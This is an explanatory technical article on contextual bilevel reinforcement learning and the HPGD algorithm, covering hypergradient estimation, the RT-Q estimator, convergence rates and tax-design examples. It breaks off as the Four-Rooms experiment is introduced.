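# Contextual bilevel reinforcement learning for incentive alignment, by Giorgia Ramponi and co-authors

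## The model: a leader who sets the terms for learning followers

Contextual bilevel reinforcement learning (CB-RL) is a mathematical model of setting incentives for people or programs that learn. A leader first sets rewards or rules. Followers then learn by experience whatever behaviour serves them best under those terms. For example, a government chooses an income tax rate and some sales taxes, but not how many hours people work or what they buy. Households adapt to the taxes, and the revenue and welfare that the government cares about depend on how they adapt. A rate that would work well if nobody changed their behaviour can turn out badly after households adjust, so the government has to judge a rate by the behaviour it will lead to.

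The model comes from *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, a 2024 paper by joint first authors Vinzenz Thoma and Barna Pásztor, with Andreas Krause, Giorgia Ramponi and Yifan Hu. They also introduce Hyper Policy Gradient Descent (HPGD), an algorithm that improves the leader's choice step by step from observations of what followers do, whatever method the followers use to learn. They prove that HPGD converges, give a variant that needs less computation for a leader who also controls how followers train, and test the method on a small navigation task and a tax model.

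Thoma, Pásztor and colleagues (2024) posted the first version of the paper on 3 June 2024 as *Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. They called the model BO-CMDP and listed model design, tax design, reward shaping and dynamic mechanism design as its uses. That summer they presented the work as a poster, *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Contextual MDPs*, at the Agentic Markets Workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, and they published the paper at NeurIPS 2024 under its present title. By then the list of uses also included contract theory and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of tuning language models to people's preferences.

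Giorgia Ramponi is an assistant professor at the University of Zurich. She completed her doctorate at Politecnico di Milano in 2021 and then worked at the ETH AI Center, where Krause was one of her advisers. The 2024 paper continues research from her doctoral years. *Learning in Non-Cooperative Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (Ramponi, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) also studied a leader who shapes the environment of an agent with different goals, but that leader could only choose from a finite set of configurations, whereas the CB-RL leader adjusts continuous quantities such as tax rates.

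### The follower's problem

Each follower faces a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s, transition probabilities for the next state, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of the same reward now. In the paper's tax model, a household's state is its accumulated assets, and its actions are the hours it works and the amounts it spends on three goods. After-tax wages add to the assets, spending reduces them, and a random shock raises or lowers them.

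A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual definitions for evaluating a policy. The value V(s) is the expected sum of discounted rewards for an agent that starts in s and follows π. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and then follows π. The advantage of a is the difference A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s). For a household, it might be the gain from working one long week now and then returning to its habits, compared with keeping to them throughout.

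The CB-RL follower does not maximise reward alone. Thoma and colleagues add a bonus λH(π; s) at each step. Here H is the entropy of the policy in state s, which is largest when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions, and λ > 0 sets the weight of the bonus. The follower therefore maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + λ H(π; sₜ) ) ]

and π* denotes the policy that does so. The bonus looks arbitrary at this point, but the leader's problem falls apart without it.

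### The leader's problem

The leader chooses a vector x. The follower's rewards, transition probabilities and starting states may all depend on x, while the states, the actions and γ stay fixed. In the tax model, x affects only the transitions and the rewards. The income tax rate changes how much of a wage reaches the household's savings, which changes the transitions. A sales tax lowers the satisfaction a household gets from spending a given amount, which changes the rewards. A one-off grant to every new household would change the starting state.

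Something else also shapes the follower's MDP, and the leader has no say in it. This is the context ξ, a random factor. The leader's problem is then to

minimise F(x) = E[ f(x, π*, ξ) ], where π* maximises J for that x and that ξ.

The function f is the leader's loss (for a government, negative social welfare), and the expectation is over ξ. The choice of x affects f both directly and through π*. HPGD estimates the hypergradient, which is the derivative that includes both effects.

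The context ξ can be side information, such as the weather, that varies from one occasion to the next and to which a single follower adapts. It can also be the follower's type, in which case the expectation is an average over a population and the same formula covers any number of followers. In the tax experiment, for example, ξ picks one of two equally large groups of households that prefer different goods. The context can also include both, so that a draw might be a household with certain tastes in a bad year.

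Under every reading, x stands outside the expectation. The leader commits to x, then ξ is drawn at random, and the follower finds its best policy for that pair, so only the follower can adapt to the context. If the leader could choose a different x for each ξ, the problem would split into separate problems with one follower each. Real leaders often can't do this; for example, one tax code applies to everybody.

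A made-up example shows how the restriction can reduce revenue. A day's work pays 100 before tax. Half of all households value a day off at 60 and the other half at 30, so the first group works at any tax rate up to 40% and the second at any rate up to 70%. A government that wants to maximize revenue and can tell the groups apart charges each group the highest rate at which it will still work, and collects an average of 55 per household. If the government must set a single rate, its best choice is 40%, which raises 40 per household. At 70%, the first group stays at home and the average falls to 35.

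### Why the follower gets a bonus for randomness

The example relied on the unstated assumption that households work when they are indifferent between working and resting. A household that values a day off at 60 is indifferent at a rate of exactly 40%, so it has several best policies, and the government collects 40 or nothing from it depending on which one it follows. The government collects 39 at a rate of 39% but nothing at 41%, and this drop can't be predicted from the slope of revenue below 40%.

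This difficulty is general. The closest earlier model comes from *Adaptive Model Design for Markov Decision Process* by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in which a designer adjusts the rewards and transitions of one agent. In their slides, Chen and colleagues call the unregularised design problem "ill-defined" when the agent has more than one optimal policy, and point out that the optimal policy can be discontinuous in the design parameter.

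Game theorists usually handle ties with a tie-breaking rule. Ramponi and colleagues used the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour; in the weak version, the follower breaks them against the leader. In the tax example, the strong rule gives a 40% tax and revenue of 40. Under the weak rule there is no best rate, because a slightly higher rate always improves on any rate below 40%, but 40% itself yields nothing. Either rule defines F when there is a tie, but revenue still drops abruptly at 40%. This drop is a serious problem for a leader who wants to use gradients to improve F, though it matters little to one who compares a handful of configurations one by one.

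The entropy bonus removes both difficulties. With it the best policy is a softmax of the Q-function:

π*(a; s) = exp( Q(s, a) / λ ) / Σ exp( Q(s, b) / λ ), with the sum over all actions b.

Here Q is the optimal Q-function, including the bonus. Every action gets some probability, and better actions get more. A small λ concentrates the policy on the best action. If rewards and transitions vary smoothly with x, so do Q and the policy. The policy is also unique. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2024), in *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity*, note that the policy does not depend on the distribution of starting states. Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, call its uniqueness "essential" for this kind of problem.

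In the tax example with λ = 5, the household works with probability 55% at a tax rate of 39% and 45% at 41%, so the probability falls gradually instead of dropping suddenly. The revenue-maximizing rate also shifts, to about 32%, where the government collects roughly 27. With λ = 1, revenue peaks at a little over 35, at a rate near 36.5%.

Whether that shift is an error depends on what the bonus represents. Chen and colleagues interpret it as bounded rationality, meaning that agents do not always find the best action and miss it more often when the stakes are small. If households behave this way, the regularised problem is the correct one, λ describes a real property of households, and 32% is the right tax. The assumption holds for software followers whose designers train them with an entropy bonus. But if followers maximise exactly, a government that sets a 32% tax collects 32 when it could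 have collected nearly 40.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, use the bonus only as a tool for solving the original problem. They prove, under standard assumptions about exploration, that as the bonus's weight goes to zero, the regularised policy tends to the optimal policy with the highest entropy. The household at 40% would then toss a coin, which breaks the tie neither for nor against the government. They also warn that a solution of the regularised problem can be "highly undesirable" for the original problem. CB-RL keeps λ fixed, so its results concern the regularised problem, and a very small λ weakens its convergence guarantee.

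### Neighbouring models

CB-RL is a special case of a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other gives its best reply. In CB-RL, the follower replies with a whole policy for an MDP that is determined partly by the leader and partly by chance. The leader moves only once. Kudo and colleagues contrast this with a two-player Markov game, where the leader also has a policy and acts at every step. In their version of that game, the follower sees the leader's action before choosing its own. Their example of a leader who only sets up the environment is a warehouse designer who adjusts the warehouse without changing each robot's built-in learning algorithm.

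Bilevel optimisation deals with problems that contain another optimisation problem. Shen, Yang and Chen (2025), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, observe that its machine learning applications had been limited to supervised learning, with static and well-behaved objectives. Proofs in bilevel optimisation commonly assume that the inner problem is strongly convex, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point. Zeng and colleagues note that policy optimisation fails this condition under the common ways of parameterising a policy. A follower in an MDP also generates its own data, so a change in x changes its policy and therefore the states the leader observes. In the contextual bilevel problems that Hu and Krause had earlier studied with three other co-authors, the inner problem was static and the samples did not depend on its solution.

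Metelli, Mutti and Restelli introduced the idea of an adjustable environment in *Configurable Markov Decision Processes* (2018). In their framework, the party that configures the environment and the agent that acts in it share one reward, as when an engineer tunes a racing car to suit its driver. Ramponi and colleagues gave each party its own reward. In their example, a supermarket owner arranges the shelves for profit, while the customer wants to buy the essentials and leave. The owner does not know the customer's reward and has to learn by trying arrangements from a list of M, each with its own transition probabilities.

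One of their experiments shows why a list of configurations is practical only for small problems. An agent crosses a three-by-three grid, and the leader sets the strength of an obstacle in the middle cell to keep the agent there as long as possible. The strength is a number between 0 and 1, which they divide into 10 or 30 values. This works for one number, but the 2024 tax model has four rates, and 30 values for each would make 810,000 configurations. Regret is the total shortfall against always using the best configuration, and its bound for the simpler of the two 2021 algorithms grows in proportion to M, the number of configurations. Replacing the list with a continuous x and a gradient avoids this problem but weakens the guarantee. The 2021 algorithms keep their regret against the best configuration on the list bounded however long they run, while a gradient method on F can guarantee only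 a stationary point, where the slope is zero, and better choices may exist elsewhere.

CB-RL also differs from most multi-agent learning, even though it allows many followers, because each follower has its own MDP and none affects another. The paper's tax experiment holds all prices at one, so when one group of households buys more of a good, nothing changes for the other group. In an actual economy, the extra demand would push the price up. Once followers interact, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, so π* has to be an equilibrium among them, which again raises the question of which equilibrium they will reach. Thoma and colleagues leave that case to future work. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2026) studies part of it, where the followers' interests are exactly opposed, and also regularises the lower-level problem.

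## How the leader computes which way to change the incentives

Changing x affects the leader's loss both directly and through the follower's policy, and a one-step example shows that these two effects can have opposite signs.

Suppose a follower acts once, choosing A or B. The leader gains 2 if the follower chooses B, and pays a bonus x for it. Before the bonus, the follower values A at 1 more than B. With λ = 0.5, the softmax formula gives the probability of B as

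p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x − 1) / 0.5)),

which is 0.50 at x = 1. The leader's expected payoff is p(2 − x), and its slope is

−p + (2 − x) · dp/dx, where dp/dx = p(1 − p) / 0.5.

The first term is the direct effect of the bonus. A slightly higher bonus costs the leader slightly more each time the follower chooses B. The second term is the effect through the follower's policy. A higher bonus makes B more likely, and the leader keeps 2 − x each time the follower chooses it. At x = 1 the two terms are −0.50 and +0.50, so they cancel, and 1 is the best bonus for this follower. A leader who considered only the direct effect would see only a cost, so it would cut the bonus to zero and earn 0.24 instead of 0.50.

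The hypergradient extends this calculation to followers who act in many states over many steps. The follower's response, dπ*/dx, is difficult to compute because π* is the outcome of a whole learning process.

### The follower's response

The usual way to get dπ*/dx starts from the fact that the follower's objective J is flat at its maximum. When x moves a little, the policy has to move so that J stays flat there. Leaving aside the constraint that probabilities sum to one, this gives

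dπ*/dx = −(∂²J/∂π²)⁻¹ · ∂²J/∂π∂x.

The matrix ∂²J/∂π², called the Hessian, has a row and a column for every state–action pair. Even a small grid with 104 cells and four moves needs a 416 × 416 matrix, and the leader would have to invert it, or solve an equivalent system, at every update. Prakash, He and colleagues, who treat a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms as leader–follower problems, warn that this computation can be numerically unstable.

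The entropy bonus offers a shortcut. Since π* is a softmax of Q/λ, the leader can differentiate the softmax itself:

dπ*(a; s)/dx = (1/λ) · π*(a; s) · ∂ₓA(s, a).

An action becomes more likely if x raises its value by more than it raises the average value of the actions in that state. Adding the same bonus to every action in a state therefore doesn't change the action probabilities there. In the example, the bonus raises the value of B at rate 1 and the average value at rate p, so ∂ₓA = 1 − p, which gives the dp/dx above.

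The leader can compute ∂ₓA as if the follower's policy were fixed, even though the value of an action today depends on the follower's later policy, which also responds to x. The follower has already chosen that policy to maximise its own value, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on that value. This argument does not apply to the leader's loss, because the follower is not trying to minimise it.

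Chen and colleagues had already derived the softmax formula for a single MDP. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* also avoids second derivatives by differentiating the equation that the regularised values satisfy. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* contributes here by extending the result to random contexts and estimating it from samples.

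### Theorems 1 and 2

Theorem 1 puts the direct effect and the response together:

dF/dx = E over ξ [ ∂₁f/∂x + E over s ~ ν, a ~ π* [ 1/(λν(s)) · ∂₂f/∂π*(a; s) · ∂ₓA(s, a) ] ].

Here ∂₁f/∂x is the change in the loss when the policy stays fixed, and ∂₂f/∂π*(a; s) is the change in the loss when action a becomes more likely in state s. The exact formula sums over all states and actions, which takes a lot of computation, so the leader draws a state from a distribution ν and divides by its probability ν(s) to correct for how often it comes up. Any ν works if it gives every state some probability, though a state with low probability under ν gets a very large weight when it comes up.

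The outer average matters when followers differ. Suppose the example also has a second type, equally common, that is indifferent between A and B before the bonus. At x = 1, this type chooses B with probability 0.88. Most of these followers would have chosen B with a smaller bonus, so the slope of the leader's payoff for this type is −0.88 + 0.21 = −0.67. The slope for the first type was zero, so the average is about −0.34 and the leader should lower the bonus.

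| Followers | Best bonus | Leader's payoff at that bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First type only | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Second type only | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| Both, with one bonus | 0.61 | 0.76 |

To find the best common bonus, the leader has to balance the slopes for the two types. These slopes change at different rates, so the best bonus is not the midpoint of 1.00 and 0.40.

When the follower acts more than once, ∂ₓA takes more work. It is the difference between ∂ₓQ(s, a) and its average over the follower's actions, and Theorem 2 gives ∂ₓQ for a fixed policy:

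∂ₓQ(s₀, a₀) = E[ Σ γᵗ · dr(sₜ, aₜ)/dx + γᵗ⁺¹ · d log P(sₜ₊₁; sₜ, aₜ)/dx · V(sₜ₊₁) ].

The first part adds up how x changes the follower's rewards along its path. The second part accounts for how x changes which states the follower reaches, so if x makes a next state more likely, the value of that state counts for more. The logarithm turns a sum over all possible next states into an average over the ones that occur. Thoma and colleagues prove the theorem by expanding Q one step at a time. The proof follows that of the policy gradient theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, except that the parameter changes the rewards and transitions instead of the policy.

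The income tax in the tax model illustrates the second part. The tax rate x affects a household's next level of savings through its after-tax wages (1 − x)wn, where w is the wage and n the hours worked. If e is the random shock to savings and ς its standard deviation, differentiating the logarithm of the bell curve gives d log P/dx = −e·w·n/ς². This derivative is positive when the shock is negative, since a higher tax makes low savings more likely. Theorem 2 then weights each outcome by its value to the household.

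### HPGD step by step

Computing these expectations exactly is infeasible in large problems, so HPGD estimates them from samples. It starts from some x₀ and repeats five steps.

1. Draw a context ξ.
2. Let the follower train in the MDP that x and ξ define, by whatever method it likes, until its policy is close to optimal. The oracle error δ measures how close.
3. Draw a state s from ν and an action a from the follower's policy in s. Sample trajectories, which are records of the states and actions the follower passes through, and estimate ∂ₓA(s, a) from them.
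4. Put the estimate into the formula of Theorem 1.
5. Move x a small distance α against the estimated hypergradient.

After the last round, HPGD returns one of the values of x it has visited, picked uniformly at random.

Theorem 2 contains an infinite discounted sum, but trajectories have to end. In step 3, the leader therefore stops the trajectory after a random number of steps T, drawn from a geometric distribution so that the chance of reaching step t is γᵗ. The undiscounted sum of reward derivatives up to T then has the same expectation as the infinite discounted sum. Cutting trajectories off at a fixed length would introduce an error.

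If x also changes the transitions, the trajectory continues for a second stretch of random length, which the leader uses to estimate V. In this stretch, half of the discount comes from the random stopping and half from explicit weights γ^(k/2). These weights keep each estimate of V bounded however long the stretch lasts. With γ = 0.99, the first stretch averages 99 steps and the second about 199.

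One such trajectory, starting from state s with action a, gives an estimate of ∂ₓQ(s, a). A second, independent trajectory from s gives an estimate of ∂ₓV(s), and subtracting the second estimate from the first gives an estimate of ∂ₓA(s, a). Thoma and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased for the follower's actual policy. Any remaining bias comes from the difference between that policy and the optimal one.

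Individual estimates can still be far off. In the bonus example with the first type at x = 1, the true slope of the payoff is zero, but a single estimate is −0.5 with probability 3/4 and +1.5 with probability 1/4. The +1.5 occurs when the first sampled action is B and the second is A. With α = 0.1, HPGD would move the bonus from its best value of 1 to either 0.95 or 1.15, and later steps would have to correct the error.

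### When the leader also collects rewards

Theorem 1 assumes that the leader knows ∂₁f and ∂₂f. That is a lot to ask, since ∂₂f says how the loss depends on the probability of every action in every state. Often, though, the leader simply collects rewards of its own as the follower acts, such as tax receipts. If r̄ is the leader's reward at each step and f is minus its expected discounted sum, Proposition 1 gives the slope of the leader's total reward:

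−dF/dx = E[ Σ γᵗ ( (1/λ) · ∂ₓA(sₜ, aₜ) · Q̄(sₜ, aₜ) + dr̄(sₜ, aₜ)/dx + ∂ₓ log P(sₜ; sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) · V̄(sₜ) ) ].

Q̄ and V̄ are the leader's own values, without an entropy bonus. The first term is the follower's response: the leader gains when x steers the follower towards actions with a high Q̄. The second is the change in the leader's own reward, and the third is the change in where the follower goes, which at t = 0 means the starting state. (Thoma and colleagues print the right-hand side as dF/dx, but F is a loss, so their equation lacks a minus sign.)

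The leader can estimate every term from trajectories that begin at the follower's ordinary starting states, so it doesn't need to know ν. In the bonus example, the leader would count the bonuses it pays instead of needing to know that the first type chooses B half the time. The sampled version is noisier because it multiplies the response term by 1/(λ(1 − γ)), which magnifies small errors in ∂ₓA. For λ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this factor is 100,000.

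### What the leader has to know

Thoma and colleagues write that HPGD "relies only on trajectory samples". This is right in that the estimator needs no information about how the follower found its policy, whereas Chen and colleagues' method required one particular learning algorithm and access to its computations. But the estimator also uses several things that a list of states and actions does not contain.

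One is λ, which scales the whole response term. Suppose the leader in the bonus example faces only the first type and believes that λ is 1 when it is really 0.5, so it underestimates the response by half. At x = 1, it computes a slope of −0.25 and lowers the bonus, even though 1 was already right. The bonus ends up near 0.57, where the leader earns 0.43 instead of 0.50. The leader knows λ if the follower is software that its own organisation trained with an entropy bonus, but it would have to estimate λ for households.

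The leader also needs the derivative of the follower's reward with respect to x. This is easy for a bonus, because the leader designed the bonus and the follower's private reward drops out of the derivative. It is harder for a sales tax, because the derivative depends on the household's tastes. In the tax model, the satisfaction a household loses from a higher tax on a good is proportional to an exponent that describes its taste for that good. For the first good, the exponent is 0.6 in one group of households and 0.1 in the other, so if both groups get equal satisfaction from consumption, the same small tax rise reduces the first group's satisfaction six times as much. To get these exponents from purchase records, a government must first fit a model of tastes.

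If x changes the transitions, the leader also needs V and the derivative of log P. It estimates V from the follower's rewards and the entropy of the follower's policy. For the income tax, this means knowing how satisfied a household is at each step and how random its choices are. A finance ministry can see wages and hours but not these two quantities, which a designer of simulated households would have.

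Of HPGD's requirements, the need for two independent trajectories from the same state has drawn the most direct criticism. Kudo and colleagues argue that this is hard to guarantee when the state space is large or continuous, particularly if the leader does not fully control the follower. A simulator can reset to any state, but a government can't return a household to last year's savings and watch it choose again. At best, the government could look for a second household of the same type with the same savings.

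Kudo and colleagues remove the restart by rearranging the response term. Within a state, averaging over the follower's actions,

E[ Q̄ · ∂ₓA ] = E[ (Q̄ − E[Q̄]) · ∂ₓQ ],

because both sides are the covariance of Q̄ and ∂ₓQ. On the left, the leader has to subtract the average of the follower's derivative, which takes the second trajectory. On the right, it subtracts the average of its own value, which it can learn from ordinary experience. In the bonus example at x = 1, the leader's value of B exceeds its average by 0.5, B occurs half the time, and dividing by λ gives 0.50, the same response as before.

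They also tested HPGD without restarts, on a grid of 104 cells with batches of only 100 samples. HPGD got worse as λ fell from 0.005 to 0.001, because a nearly deterministic follower rarely tries two different actions in the same cell. Their own method was less affected, but it too makes a strong assumption, that the leader can read the follower's policy and value functions directly. They say a leader can often estimate both from samples. So the rearrangement makes the data easier to collect, but the leader still needs more than trajectories.

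### RT-Q: a cheaper estimate for a leader who runs the training

A leader who trains the followers itself already has most of this information, and its main concern is computing time. HPGD retrains a follower for every update of x. Followers can learn by soft Q-learning, which adjusts its estimate of Q slightly after each observed step. Thoma and colleagues show that this method needs a number of steps proportional to K·2ᴷ to reduce the policy's mean squared error to order 2⁻ᴷ. For K = 10, that is 10,240 steps times a constant that depends on the problem.

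Randomly truncated soft Q-learning (RT-Q) usually stops much earlier. Let g₁, g₂, …, g_K be the hypergradient estimates that the leader would get by stopping after t₁, t₂, …, t_K steps, where tₖ is proportional to k·2ᵏ. The last and best of them is a telescoping sum:

g_K = g₁ + (g₂ − g₁) + (g₃ − g₂) + … + (g_K − g_(K−1)).

RT-Q computes g₁ and just one of the differences. It picks a level k between 1 and K − 1 with probability pₖ proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, trains up to step tₖ₊₁, and uses

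g₁ + (gₖ₊₁ − gₖ) / pₖ.

Dividing by pₖ makes up for the differences RT-Q skipped, so the estimate's average over k is exactly that of g_K. With K = 10, RT-Q picks k = 1 about half the time and trains for 8 units. It picks k = 9 on average once in 511 draws and trains for the full 10,240 units. The average is about 108 units, roughly a 95th of the full amount.

The rare long runs carry a weight of 511, so the estimate would be too noisy to use unless gₖ₊₁ and gₖ were close at high levels. Hu and Krause had used the same idea for their static problems. In an MDP, though, two single trajectories can differ a lot even when their policies are almost identical. RT-Q therefore averages 2ᵏ trajectory estimates for each policy at level k. It also draws one action from the later policy, uses it for both estimates, and corrects the earlier policy's estimate by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities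 for that action (importance sampling).

With these measures, the mean squared difference at level k shrinks like 2⁻ᵏ. That just offsets the weight, so each level adds about the same amount to the variance. Theorem 4 states the result:

| Order of magnitude | Ordinary soft Q-learning | RT-Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 2^(−K/2) | 2^(−K/2) |
| Variance | 1 | K |
| Expected training steps | K·2ᴷ | K² |

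The averaging adds a modest amount of work. For K = 10, it takes about nine trajectory estimates per policy on average, compared with one for ordinary HPGD. Since K grows like log(1/δ), K² steps grow like (log(1/δ))², although the paper's introduction gives log(1/δ).

How much RT-Q reduces total training depends on how the extra noise affects the number of updates. If ten times the variance required ten times as many updates, total training for K = 10 would still fall about ninefold. The hidden constants could change that figure substantially. The proof bounds the importance-sampling ratio using the smallest probability that a softmax policy can give to any action, and its lower bound on that probability shrinks exponentially in 1/(λ(1 − γ)). With rewards of at most 1, λ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the lower bound is below e⁻⁴⁰. The theorem's guarantee is therefore very weak for small λ, although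 two well-trained policies should be close enough to keep the actual ratio near one.

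## The convergence guarantee and the experiments

HPGD follows estimates of the hypergradient that are noisy and, because followers never train to perfection, slightly biased. Theorem 3 in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* limits how large the true hypergradient can still be after T updates with step size α:

E[ ‖dF/dx‖² ] = O( 1/(αT) + δ + α ).

Here dF/dx is the hypergradient at the value of x that HPGD returns, and O(·) hides constants that do not depend on T, δ or α.

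The three terms come from adding up the progress made by each update. On average, an update lowers F by about α‖dF/dx‖², but the bias can reduce this decrease by order αδ and the noise by order α². Over all T updates, F cannot fall by more than the gap between its starting value and its minimum, so the hypergradient can't stay large for long. Dividing everything by αT leaves 1/(αT) for the starting error, δ for the bias and α for the noise.

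A larger step size removes the starting error sooner but adds more noise. These effects balance when α is of order 1/√T, and if followers also train until δ is of order 1/√T, the whole bound shrinks like 1/√T. The leader therefore needs about ε⁻² updates to bring the expected squared hypergradient below a target accuracy ε, and halving ε quadruples that number. Thoma and colleagues note that this matches a known lower bound for minimising smooth, nonconvex functions from noisy gradients.

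The theorem guarantees only a stationary point, and a choice of x where the slope is small can still be a bad one. In the tax example with λ = 5, the household that values a day off at 60 works with probability 0.000006 at a tax rate of 100%, so the government collects almost nothing. The slope of revenue there is about −0.012 and its square is 0.00014, so a 100% tax meets a target of ε = 0.001, even though a 32% tax would bring in 27.

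### Which followers are accurate enough

Theorem 3 relies on an oracle condition. For every x and every context, the largest squared gap between the follower's actual and optimal action probabilities must average at most δ². The largest gap is over all states and actions, so the follower has to be nearly right even in states it rarely visits. Thoma and colleagues check the condition for four learning methods:

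| Follower's method | Steps to reach oracle error δ | Requirement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft value iteration | log(1/δ) | Known transition probabilities |
| Natural policy gradient | log(1/δ) | Exact gradients |
| Soft Q-learning | log(1/δ)/δ² | Enough exploration of all states and actions |
| Ordinary policy gradient | No rate, only convergence in the limit | Exact gradients |

Soft value iteration recomputes the value of every state in each sweep, which multiplies the error by γ. With γ = 0.99, λ = 0.001 and rewards of at most 1, the proof's bound reaches δ = 0.01 after about 1,600 sweeps, and each halving of δ takes 69 more. Soft Q-learning learns only from observed steps, which is closer to how a household or a robot would learn, but halving δ takes roughly four times as many steps as reaching the original δ.

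### The total cost, and faster methods since

With soft Q-learning followers, the leader makes about ε⁻² updates. Theorem 3 requires δ to be of order ε, so each update takes about ε⁻² follower steps. The total is ε⁻⁴ follower steps up to logarithmic factors, so halving ε multiplies it by about 16. Zeng and colleagues report the same rate for this method.

The comparison table in the 2024 paper can mislead because it uses δ for both the oracle error and the target, defined by ‖dF/dx‖² ≤ δ². Multiplying the table's δ⁻⁴ updates by its δ⁻² follower steps gives δ⁻⁶, or ε⁻³, while Theorem 3 as stated gives ε⁻⁴.

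A small change to the proof would justify ε⁻³ after all. The bias reduces each update's progress by at most α times the product of the hypergradient's size and the bias. Since ab ≤ a²/2 + b²/2, half of that progress remains, minus a term that depends on the square of the bias. The δ in the theorem then becomes δ², so followers need only reach an error of √ε, which takes about ε⁻¹ steps instead of ε⁻².

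A leader who controls the training can reduce the total further with RT-Q. Its number of training steps and its variance grow only like powers of log(1/δ), so Theorems 3 and 4 together give a total of about ε⁻², again up to logarithmic factors.

This is the right figure to compare with the later methods, since they train the follower themselves. Gaur and colleagues reached ε⁻³ in 2025 with a penalty method, which avoids second derivatives by adding the follower's shortfall from its optimum to the leader's loss. Zeng and colleagues match that rate with an algorithm that updates x and the follower's policy in the same loop. Unlike HPGD, where the leader chooses α and δ to suit T, their algorithm doesn't require a target accuracy to be fixed in advance. In July 2026, *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal) reduced the rate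 to ε⁻².

Saxena and colleagues trace the improvement to the gradient estimate. The penalty method's gradient has an error of order σ, and making σ smaller increases the sampling noise, so each of its ε⁻¹ updates needs about ε⁻² samples. Saxena and colleagues instead differentiate the softmax policy, as HPGD does, and need only about ε⁻¹ samples per update. Their bound includes errors that more samples do not remove, which come from the limits of the functions that represent the policy and its values. They also assume that the follower's objective satisfies a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which means its gradient can be small only near the optimum.

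| Method | Total cost, up to logarithms | Random contexts | x can change transitions | Who runs the follower's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HPGD with soft Q-learning | ε⁻⁴ | Yes | Yes | The follower |
| HPGD with RT-Q | ε⁻² | Yes | Yes | The leader |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed λ | ε⁻³ | No | No | The leader |
| Saxena and colleagues | ε⁻² | No | No | The leader |

So the newer rates are for an easier problem. When there is only one MDP, the leader can train one follower and then average many samples of its behaviour. With contexts, each new draw of ξ has its own optimal policy, and the leader can reuse a trained follower only if the same context comes up again. But the newer method from Saxena and colleagues allows continuous states and actions, while the proofs for HPGD need finite sets of both.

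### What a small λ costs

These rates leave out the constants, which can be enormous. Where x affects transitions, the proof of Theorem 3 needs δ to be at most half the smallest probability that the optimal policy gives to any action. The worst-case lower bound on that probability, from RT-Q's proof, is roughly exp(−2R/(λ(1 − γ))), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 1, λ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, this is about exp(−200,000). Standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about exp(−745), so no follower could train to that accuracy.

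The true smallest probability is usually far larger, but it can still be small. If a wrong move delays a reward of 1 by two steps, it lowers the follower's return by about 0.02. With λ = 0.001, the softmax then makes the wrong move about exp(−20) times as likely as the right one, or about two in a billion. When x changes only the rewards, the proof works without the requirement, but the bound on the bias is still loose. The bound contains the factor 1/(λm(1 − γ)²), where m is the smallest probability that the leader's sampling distribution ν gives to any state. With 100 states and the same λ and γ, this factor is at least a billion.

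The proof's limit on the step size also has a gap. It uses the smoothness of f as a function of x and π, but the argument requires F to be smooth, which also depends on the second derivative of the follower's response π* with respect to x. In the bonus example, this derivative grows like 1/λ², so the safe step size shrinks as λ does. The stated assumptions bound the first derivatives of the rewards and transitions but not the second, so they don't guarantee that F is smooth. A further assumption, which is mild for smooth reward formulas, would fix this.

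When followers actually maximise reward without a bonus, a small λ keeps the regularised problem close to the leader's real one but makes the guarantee almost useless. Increasing λ makes the guarantee useful, but the regularised problem may then have a different solution from the real one.

Zeng and colleagues demonstrate the second risk on a 10 × 10 grid. The leader places a goal, and the follower's reward is minus its distance from that goal. The leader wants the goal near the centre but also wants the follower to favour moves down and to the right. The grid is small enough to compute the leader's unregularised loss exactly. When they ran their algorithm with a large fixed λ, it stopped well short of the best loss, and a smaller fixed λ also did worse than a λ that shrank during training. This is only one small example and they did not test HPGD on it, but HPGD also keeps λ fixed.

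As a remedy, Ramponi and co-authors let λ shrink as the algorithm runs, in proportion to k^(−1/20) after k updates. Halving λ therefore takes about a million times as many updates. With this schedule they prove convergence to a stationary point of the original problem, using a number of samples that grows as ε⁻¹⁰. Making ε ten times smaller takes ten billion times as many samples, compared with a thousand times as many at fixed λ.

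The proof also assumes that the Hessian of the follower's objective with respect to the policy's parameters is invertible. The softmax parameters used in the analysis can't satisfy this assumption as stated, because adding the same number to all of a state's parameters leaves the policy unchanged. So the dilemma can be resolved in principle, but the method is slow and its theory needs some correction.

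### Four-Rooms: steering a follower through a marked cell

The first experiment in the 2024 paper uses a small grid of four connected rooms. The follower starts in a fixed cell and earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The context is which of two equally likely cells is the goal. A move goes in the intended direction with probability 2/3 and is random otherwise. The reward is discounted with γ = 0.99, so it is worth more if the follower reaches the goal sooner.

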